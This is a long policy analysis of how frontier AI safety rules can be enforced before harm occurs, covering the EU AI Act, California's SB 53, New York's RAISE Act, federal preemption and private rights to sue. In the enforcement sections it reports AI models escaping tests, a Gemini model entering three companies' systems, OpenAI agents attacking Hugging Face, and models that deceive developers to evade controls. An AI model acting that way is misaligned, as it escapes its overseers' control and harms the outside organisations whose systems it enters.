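Regulators in other fields already enforce rules before harm occurs. A fire inspector who finds a nightclub's emergency exit chained shut can fine the owner immediately, even if nobody has complained and there has been no fire. The inspector doesn't have to estimate the chance of a fire, because the legislature considered that risk when it required exits to open.

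Several recent laws require frontier AI developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents or submit to audits. A developer that doesn't comply has broken the law even if its models never hurt anyone. The regulator does not have to show that it was injured or estimate the risk, and it can act while the company is still able to pay a penalty.

Enforcing a safety duty before harm occurs is only as effective as the duty itself. Open fire exits clearly save lives, but it is unclear what precaution would do the same for an AI model that might help someone make a virus. Legislators have therefore mostly required documents, and a company can publish an excellent safety plan and still build a dangerous model.

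### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, companies offering these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

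Suppose biologists suspect that a model sold in Europe gives useful advice to people who make viruses. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

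*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out detailed procedures that let the Commission ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and any access that the developer's own employees have. The developer therefore cannot limit the Commission to a guided demonstration. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the examiners were doing.

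If the examination raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request specific precautions, such as better filters on questions about biology. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

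These are called requests, but the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one. Under Article 101, the fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information or access, or ignored a request, but it does not have to find that anyone was harmed.

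All this could take months, so the July procedures also allow temporary orders. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market once it provisionally finds that the developer has broken the Act. The four nonprofits want something similar from the court in San Francisco, but the Commission's orders would cover one developer at a time, and it can act without first losing staff time. A developer would probably contest such an order. The Act authorises the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a company could argue that barring a model from sale is a new power rather than a procedure.

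### Experts in place of a plaintiff

A regulator that waits for complaints can miss the same dangers as a court. The Act addresses this with a scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. An alert about a model's advice on viruses, for example, would have to explain the facts and the reasons for concern, but it would not have to identify potential victims.

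The panel can therefore do some of what a claimant would do without having to be one. It can gather its own information and ask the Commission to demand more from a company. But it can act only if at least a simple majority of its members agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. That means at least 31 experts when the panel has all 60 members.

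The panel also has less power than a successful plaintiff. A judge who accepts a claim normally has to grant some remedy, whereas Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The panel appears to have no way to make the Commission act. It does not seem to have made any alert public so far.

Other people can also report problems to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This partly fills the gap left by Article 85, under which complaints go to national authorities that don't supervise these models. Under the July procedures, only companies that build products on the model and have made a formal complaint have a right to comment before the Commission drops a case.

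### What has the Commission done so far?

The European Commission has mostly asked questions. It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor the models after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, partly to help copyright owners find out whether companies had used their work. This larger set therefore mainly served people who, like the authors in the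 Anthropic settlement, could already sue.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that models had got out of tests. Google then disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

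On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained the follow-up to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the reports had not given her an overall picture, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

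The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, withdrawal or formal evaluation under these powers. Four months is short for EU enforcement, but a developer can train and release another model in that time.

### Do the rules cover a model in a test?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers tests, because Article 2 excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the Act's coverage of tests as a central question of the first enforcement effort.

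Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules leave Europeans unprotected in this phase. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

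The rest of the Act gives the Commission's position some support. It requires a company to notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and that duty would make little sense if the Commission had no authority before release. But the exclusion for activity before release is plainly worded, and the EU's Court of Justice might well give it more weight.

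Even on Regnier's reading, the loss of control has to affect Europe's internal market. If agents took over a developer's own computers in California and engineers stopped them there, the Commission might have nothing to enforce. Yet the incident could reveal as much about the danger as one in which agents broke into a French hospital's computers. Safety regulators most need to hear about incidents with no outside victim, because no lawsuit will bring them to light.

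### Can 125 people check the developers' claims?

The AI Office has around 125 staff, who handle copyright, consumer-facing systems and support for European AI companies as well as safety. Benifei thinks it needs far more staff. Examiners also have to understand a model well enough to notice what its developer left out, and developers are eager to hire people who can do that.

The office therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November, three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and the EU should be able to verify information such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. The signatories also want the Commission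 to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals.

The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser and is building secure environments to test models itself, but it needs access to the models. For months, American export controls kept it from getting access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. An EU official admitted to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but it's hard to see how it could fairly do so if the American government had forbidden the company to comply.

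Most of the companies the EU regulator supervises are American. President Trump opposes regulating the industry, and earlier EU investigations of technology companies angered the US government. The regulator doesn't need a claimant to pursue a case, but fear of a trade dispute could make it slow to open one.

### The fight over SB 1047

American states have much weaker powers than the Commission, partly because of a 2024 dispute in California over whether a company should face penalties before its product has harmed anyone.

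Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. An earlier version would have let the attorney general seek penalties for breaking these rules even if nobody had been hurt. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

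Anthropic objected to penalizing AI companies before harm occurs in a July 2024 letter. It argued that such penalties make sense in mature industries, where good practice is well understood, but that good practice in AI safety was still a subject of original research. It said that rules officials wrote at that stage would probably be wrong, and that companies might then spend their effort on satisfying the rules instead of making models safer.

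It proposed that each company write its own plan and be liable if a catastrophe followed. The quality of the plan would help determine whether the company had been careful enough. The state could still act before a catastrophe if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets (the judgment-proof problem). If, as Anthropic argues, nobody knows how to make these models safe, a company's own plan may be as mistaken as an official's rule. A bad rule wastes money at every company at once and may crowd out better ideas, but a bad company plan could cause a catastrophe, and the company would not pay for most of the damage.

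People who think the catastrophe is unlikely will worry more about the wasted money. Anthropic did not think it unlikely, so its objection deserves to be taken seriously. The fire inspector's rule works because people learned from many fires, and AI has had no comparable disasters to learn from.

Wiener largely accepted the point and amended the bill in August so that the attorney general could seek these penalties only after actual harm or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it chose which models to cover by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

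### What California and New York enacted

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law by Wiener, SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then cut it back to resemble California's law before it took effect. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Broadly the same |
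| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Can private persons sue? | No, except employees over retaliation | No |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its central idea is close to the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that allowed action before harm. Each developer decides what its framework contains, but breaks the law if it fails to publish the framework, fails to follow it or makes misleading statements about it. The law leaves out the other half of the proposal, a special rule on liability after a catastrophe, and has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that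 is too dangerous.

When a law holds companies to their own safety promises, violations are fairly easy to prove, since the attorney general can compare each company's promises with its conduct. Such a law also rewards vague promises. A company that promises to test every model for sixty days breaks the law if it stops after fifty, while a company that promises "appropriate" testing could stop after ten and argue that this was appropriate.

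SB 53 goes further than the EU rules, which exclude testing, by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally and regularly send the state a summary. But they must report losing control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody was injured and the intrusion happened during a test, though that test was meant to measure hacking and not deception.

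### What is a million dollars to a frontier developer?

Consider a company with revenue of $40 billion a year. It takes in about $76,000 a minute.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Time the company needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, a later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion (3% of turnover) | 11 days |

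The state penalties are probably large enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but they are far too small to make it keep an expensive promise. Suppose a company promises in its framework to use the $3 billion safeguard from the earlier example. If it quietly drops the safeguard, it saves $3 billion and risks a $1 million fine. A prosecutor might count several violations, but it would take 3,000 of them for the fines to match the saving.

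Breaking the promise could have other consequences for the company. An attorney general could add a claim for deceiving the public, and after an accident the victims could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. Employees might also leave or go to the press. Most of these pressures would exist without SB 53, which mainly strengthens them by forcing the company to write the promise down.

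Even the European fine would be less than the safeguard costs in a single year. Regulators' power to withdraw a model is the greater threat. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from Europe, losing that market would cost it up to $10 billion a year until it complied.

### Will Congress override the states?

The technology industry wants one national set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget balance by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence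 of what a few rules for frontier developers cost.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have made little progress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no authority to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast.

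The bill that matters most for catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The requirements would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

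The bill grew out of a broader draft from June, which suggests how strict a federal law might be. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require independent audits every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about 0.9% of revenue for the company with $40 billion in revenue. That is less than the European maximum but hundreds of times more than a single violation costs under SB 53. The sponsors may have changed these terms since, so the draft is a guide to the drafters' thinking and not to what Congress will pass.

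In return, the bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Laws that apply to businesses generally would remain in force, so the attorneys general could probably continue their consumer and nuisance suits against OpenAI.

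On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes that clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. By 29 November she had not released the full text. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a full House vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new House, which the Democrats won in November.

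Whether a federal law sets a minimum standard or replaces state laws entirely matters most if a future administration loses interest in enforcing it. If a president told the federal agency to enforce the law lightly, as Trump did with disparate impact, and the federal law had replaced all the state ones, nobody else could enforce these duties. If the federal law only set a minimum, California's attorney general could still enforce a stricter state law.

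However, the industry would still object to a patchwork of laws, and courts would have to compare laws that are strict in different ways. If the federal law required two audits a year and a state required one but fined companies ten times as much, it would be unclear which law protected people more.

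## Which changes to the rules on who may sue would help, and what would they cost?

Only California's attorney general can ask a court to penalise a breach of SB 53. Legislatures could reduce this dependence on one official by letting other people sue, and they could copy several existing models, mostly from environmental, consumer and anti-fraud law.

To compare these approaches, suppose a frontier developer's published safety framework promises sixty days of outside testing before each release to measure how much the new model would help someone make a virus. A rival is about to launch, so the company releases a model without the testing. It has broken the law, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but nobody has been hurt.

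In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, similarly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. But it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project could not make a judge decide the dispute.

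### Citizen suits

The Clean Air Act lets any person sue a factory that is breaking its emission limits. The plaintiff must warn the factory and the government sixty days beforehand, and cannot sue if officials are already pursuing the case in court. A judge can order the factory to comply and impose penalties of more than $120,000 a day for each violation. The penalties go mainly to the Treasury, so the plaintiff receives little money beyond legal costs.

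Citizen suits can succeed, but slowly. In 2010 two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil over illegal emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas. They won a $14.25 million penalty, but the appeals did not end until 2025. An AI model that was at the frontier when such a suit was filed would be obsolete long before the case ended.

Although the Act says "any person", a plaintiff in federal court still needs standing. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had repeatedly discharged too much mercury into a South Carolina river. The trial judge found no harm to the environment, but the Supreme Court let the case proceed because local people had stopped fishing and swimming there out of reasonable concern. Someone who worries about an untested AI model has no similar place to stop using, and under *Clapper* any money she spends on precautions would not give her standing.

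Congress could pass a citizen-suit law for AI safety, but *TransUnion* limits what it would achieve. Congress can recognise a real injury that courts previously ignored, but it cannot turn a breach of the law into an injury just by saying so. The Supreme Court gave the example of a woman who drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely, which is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit" (quoted in Goldberg and Hansen, *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*). The public is in much the same position after the skipped test.

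*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) is an even closer parallel. A Chicago company had failed for years to file reports on its hazardous chemicals, then filed them after an environmental group gave notice of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing, because penalties paid to the Treasury would not make up for the late reports. By the same reasoning, a developer could run the sixty-day test during the sixty-day notice period and defeat the suit. The notice would have led to the test, but the public would have used an untested model for months and the company would have paid nothing.

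Congress might do better to give people a right to the test results. A legal right to information was enough to let the voters in *Akins* sue. A group that advises hospitals on which models to buy could say that it needed the results for its work. If the company never ran the test, an order to publish the results might force it to run one, though a judge might accept an admission that there were no results.

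States have more freedom, because Article III does not bind state courts. In 1986 California voters passed Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone acting in the public interest can sue over a missing warning after giving sixty days' notice, without having to show an injury, and keeps a quarter of any penalty. A similar clause in SB 53 would let the Midas Project take its accusation to court.

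Proposition 65 also shows how such a clause can go wrong. In 2018 a private group persuaded a judge that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when the beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the next year. Because a sign is cheaper than a lawsuit, many businesses now post warnings whether or not there is much danger.

### Suits by associations

European countries more often give organisations the right to sue. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined tax, benefits, debt and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud, and local authorities used it mostly in poor neighbourhoods. A coalition including civil liberties groups sued the state. Dutch law lets an association sue to protect other people's similar interests, so the groups did not have to find anyone the system had wrongly flagged.

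In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government had refused to reveal how the system calculated risk, so nobody could check whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal.

The SyRI judges could rule without an individual victim because the state was using real people's data, which affects their privacy even if the system never flags them. A Dutch association that sued over the skipped test would have to show that the developer owed a duty to the people the association represents. The AI Act's testing rules might create one if the model was on sale in Europe, but the developer would argue that those rules protect the public in general. Since 2020 Dutch law has also required such organisations to show that they are representative, well governed and adequately funded.

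Brazil has gone further. Its consumer code of 1990 recognises diffuse interests, which cannot be divided into individual shares and belong to people who cannot be listed and are connected only by circumstances. Clean air is the standard example. Public prosecutors, government bodies and associations that have existed for at least a year can sue to protect such an interest, and any damages normally go to a public fund. Such a lawsuit comes very close to a claim for what Smuha calls societal harm.

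In 2018 Idec, a consumer group, used these rules to sue the operator of a São Paulo metro line. The operator had installed platform doors with cameras that estimated the age, sex and emotions of passengers looking at advertisements. In 2021 a judge ordered the operator to pay 100,000 reais, then about $20,000, for the collective harm to passengers, without requiring Idec to name any of them.

An association could make a similar argument about the skipped test, because everybody exposed to the model shares an interest in its safety that can't be divided among them. It could ask a court to stop sales until the test was complete, though it would still have to connect the test to a duty under Brazilian law. The metro case suggests that damages would not worry a frontier developer, so the court order would matter more.

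### Paying people to sue for the state

The reforms described so far help only if outsiders learn of the skipped test. The people most likely to know are engineers who may hold shares worth millions of dollars, and they need a reason to speak up.

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War, lets a person with evidence of fraud against the federal government sue on the government's behalf. She files in secret so that officials can investigate and decide whether to take over. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss, and she gets between 15% and 30% of any money recovered. People filed 979 of these suits in the 2024 financial year.

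Suppose the developer has a $200 million federal contract and falsely certified that it follows its safety framework. If a court found that the agency would have paid nothing had it known the truth, the company could owe $600 million, and an engineer who exposed the lie could receive $90 million to $180 million. She would have no case without the government contract, and even with it she would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false and that the statement mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

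Rewards also avoid the standing problem. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that informants have standing because the government, which has lost money, has in effect assigned them part of its claim. Congress could try to do the same with penalties for breaking an AI safety law, but courts might not accept this because the government would have lost no money. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the existing reward system is unconstitutional because it gives government power to people no official has appointed, though other courts have upheld it.

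A reward must also be large enough to persuade someone to come forward. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million late in the process. A reward of a quarter of the penalty would therefore be at most $250,000, which is not much for an engineer who expects to lose her job and perhaps her career.

California's Private Attorneys General Act, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 92* (2024) amended, lets an "aggrieved" employee sue on behalf of herself and her colleagues to collect penalties for the state over breaches of employment law. An employee is aggrieved only if the employer broke the rule in her own case. Legislators would have to drop that condition from a similar law before anyone could use it against the skipped test.

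The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants for evidence without asking them to sue. If the agency wins more than $1 million, an informant can receive 10% to 30% of what it collects. Officials decide which cases to bring, but an informant gets no money if the agency doesn't act.

### Protecting employees

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers rather than paying them to do so. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that the injunction stays in force while the company appeals, so an engineer could keep her job during litigation that might last years.

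The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. But the law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, including a company's failure to follow its own framework (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). An engineer who reported the skipped test would therefore not have to show that skipping it could have killed anyone.

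The protection covers employees, but not contractors or the outside organisations that evaluate models. Companies often use outsiders for this work. In the example, the testers whose sixty days the company cancelled would be among the first to know about the breach, and the company could retaliate by never hiring them again.

The penalty for retaliation under California's new AI law is only $10,000, although the employee's own suit could cost the company far more. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law leaves unclear whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one.

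An employee's claim is about her own treatment. If the company fires her, a judge can reinstate her, but her suit does not make the company run the test. She has no claim if the company leaves her alone and keeps selling the model. Her report can still start a public case. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for workers who know about unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

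### Making officials act

SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. This protects the people who make them, but the public may never learn if the attorney general ignores a warning.

Smuha suggests borrowing three protections from European environmental law, none of which depends on an individual's injury. The first is public oversight, including a published assessment of a system's effects on society before anyone uses it, with a chance for the public to comment. The second is public monitoring by an agency that gathers and publishes independent information, as the European Environment Agency does. The third is a set of procedural rights that let people obtain information, take part in public decisions and challenge those decisions in court.

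Oversight would work best when a company skips a test. If companies had to send test results to a regulator before release, officials would notice a missing report without anyone having to complain. A monitoring agency with access to the model could also run its own tests to fill some of the gaps. Smuha warns that harm to something like the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. A model's knowledge of viruses is somewhat easier to measure, though experts disagree about how well test results predict real attacks.

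Smuha's procedural rights fit less well, because they mainly concern decisions by public authorities, and a company doesn't need government permission to release a model in California. If the law required a licence, people could challenge the decision to grant it. Smuha also suggests exploring similar rights against private companies whose systems shape public life, such as social media platforms.

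These rights may be more useful to communities that already feel a system's effects. Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, gives the example of navigation apps that send traffic through residential streets. The residents may never have used the apps, so data protection law does little for them, but they can organise because they live on the same roads. Tennison recommends consulting such communities before companies use a system, and allowing collective redress for harms that look too small individually. The people at risk from the untested model have no such connection.

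A more modest reform would let anyone ask a regulator to act and require the regulator to give reasons if it refused. American law already does this for requests to make rules, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* began with such a petition. It does much less for requests to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, though legislators can write an exception into a particular statute.

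Lawmakers could copy an existing EU procedure for AI. Environmental organisations can ask EU bodies to reconsider a decision or a failure to act under environmental law, and can go to the EU's courts if they are not satisfied with the answer. Since 2023, groups of at least 4,000 people from five or more member countries have been able to make the same request.

Such a right takes up officials' time. If 1,000 people each complained to the AI Office and each reply took two days, the work would occupy about nine of its 125 staff for a year. Requiring a minimum number of signatures would reduce this work, and a regulator could avoid warning the company by giving its reasons only after it had closed an investigation.

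Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who speaks for people not yet born. Under a 2015 law, the Commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations. The bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow these unless they have a good reason not to. The Commissioner opposed a motorway costing more than £1 billion, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, partly because of its cost. The office has no power over companies and cannot sue them, so a commissioner with the same powers in California could only ask why the attorney general had not acted.

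Hungary created a stronger office in 2008 that could investigate private polluters and take part in court cases. Parliament reduced it to a deputy's post starting in 2012. If an official could enforce SB 53 when the attorney general would not, that official could act on the skipped test within days, but the legislature could quickly abolish the office.

The reforms would work as follows in the skipped-test case:

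| Reform | Who gets a claim? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal citizen suit | Probably nobody, unless Congress creates a right to the results | Sixty days after notice |
| State citizen suit, as under Proposition 65 | Anyone | Sixty days after notice |
| Association suit, as in the Netherlands | A qualified organisation, if the developer owed a duty to the people it represents | Once it learns of the breach and has tried to negotiate |
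| Diffuse interests, as in Brazil | Prosecutors and established associations | Once they learn of the breach |
| Rewards, as under the False Claims Act | An insider, if the company lied to the government for money | Once she has evidence |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee, over her own treatment only | After the company retaliates |
| Commissioner for future generations | Nobody, unless the office has power to sue | Once the office learns of the breach |
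| Right to a regulator's reasons | Anyone, against the regulator | After it refuses or misses a deadline |
| Public oversight and monitoring | Nobody, but the regulator may find the breach itself | Before or soon after release |

### Would lawyers abuse a right to sue?

Goldberg and Hansen argue in a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, that only governments should enforce AI rules and that private suits should compensate people for injuries. Their main evidence comes from an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people could sue over a violation of the law without showing any other harm. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. A study they cite found that plaintiffs received $506 on average, compared with $11.5 million for the lawyers.

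The last comparison is misleading because it sets one person's share against the whole legal team's fee. If the lawyers took a third of a settlement, an $11.5 million fee would leave $23 million for the class, or $506 each for about 45,000 people. The study came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Goldberg and Hansen both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies in such suits.

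The number of cases has grown, and defendants are under pressure to settle. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion for scanning 9,500 employees' fingerprints without the proper disclosures. It settled for about $9 million, and in 2024 Illinois changed the law so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. Most of the money from private Proposition 65 settlements also goes to lawyers' fees.

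According to Goldberg and Hansen, the abuses that led California to restrict its Unfair Competition Law in 2004 included suits against nail salons for using the same bottle of polish on several customers. A salon will pay a few thousand dollars to avoid a trial even when the claim is weak, but the large developers that SB 53 mainly covers can afford to fight a bad case.

Legislators can also remove most of the profit from suing. They could limit private plaintiffs to an injunction, send any penalties to the state and let judges refuse to award legal fees in trivial cases. A notice period would let companies correct honest mistakes. Goldberg and Hansen themselves report that California's attorney general brought companies into compliance in 75% of the cases where he sent notices under the state's privacy law. But if plaintiffs can't win damages or much in legal fees, only well-funded advocacy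 groups will sue, and they may choose cases that attract donors.

### Would judges end up making AI policy?

According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's leaders have argued that releasing AI widely makes society safer because more people can help build defences, and they compare this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts. A judge who granted the San Francisco nonprofits' freeze would have to take a side in this debate after hearing only the experts the parties had chosen, and could not easily revise the answer every year as the technology changed.

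The skipped test raises a much narrower question, whether the company did what it had promised. Judges routinely answer such questions in contract cases. The legislature would already have decided that companies must keep their safety promises, so the judge would not be making policy. This is a good reason to attach any new right to sue to a specific duty rather than to a general idea of unfairness or danger.

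Even narrow cases can produce conflicting orders if many people can bring them. The nonprofits, Florida and eight other states already want courts to limit how OpenAI develops models, and each has proposed a different test. OpenAI could obey several restrictions at once by following the strictest, but then the judge who imposed it would set the rule for the whole country.

Sometimes a company cannot meet all its obligations at once. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the company complained that this conflicted with its privacy promises. For safety duties, a state legislature could reduce such conflicts by sending every case to one court and, like the Clean Air Act, barring private suits while officials are pursuing the same breach. Neither step would bind courts in other states,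 so only Congress could solve the problem nationally.

### Could people use the same rights against safety?

People can also sue to stop companies from taking precautions, as the chatbot subscribers did when they challenged the alleged slowdown agreement. In 2021 Texas passed a law that lets users sue large social media companies for removing posts because of the viewpoint they express. Another state could let users sue over a chatbot's refusals, and a company fearing thousands of such suits might weaken the filters that block help with viruses.

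Opponents of wind farms and railways use environmental review rules to delay projects that would reduce pollution, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in these cases. If people could challenge a licence for an AI model, a competitor might pay someone to do it. Legislators could let only independent nonprofits sue, and could allow suits only against companies that had tested too little.

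Preventing companies from promising less is harder. SB 53 already rewards vague promises, and a developer can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days. The threat of private suits would give it another reason to promise less. A legal minimum length of testing would prevent this, but officials would then have to decide how much testing is enough, which raises Anthropic's objection to SB 1047 again.
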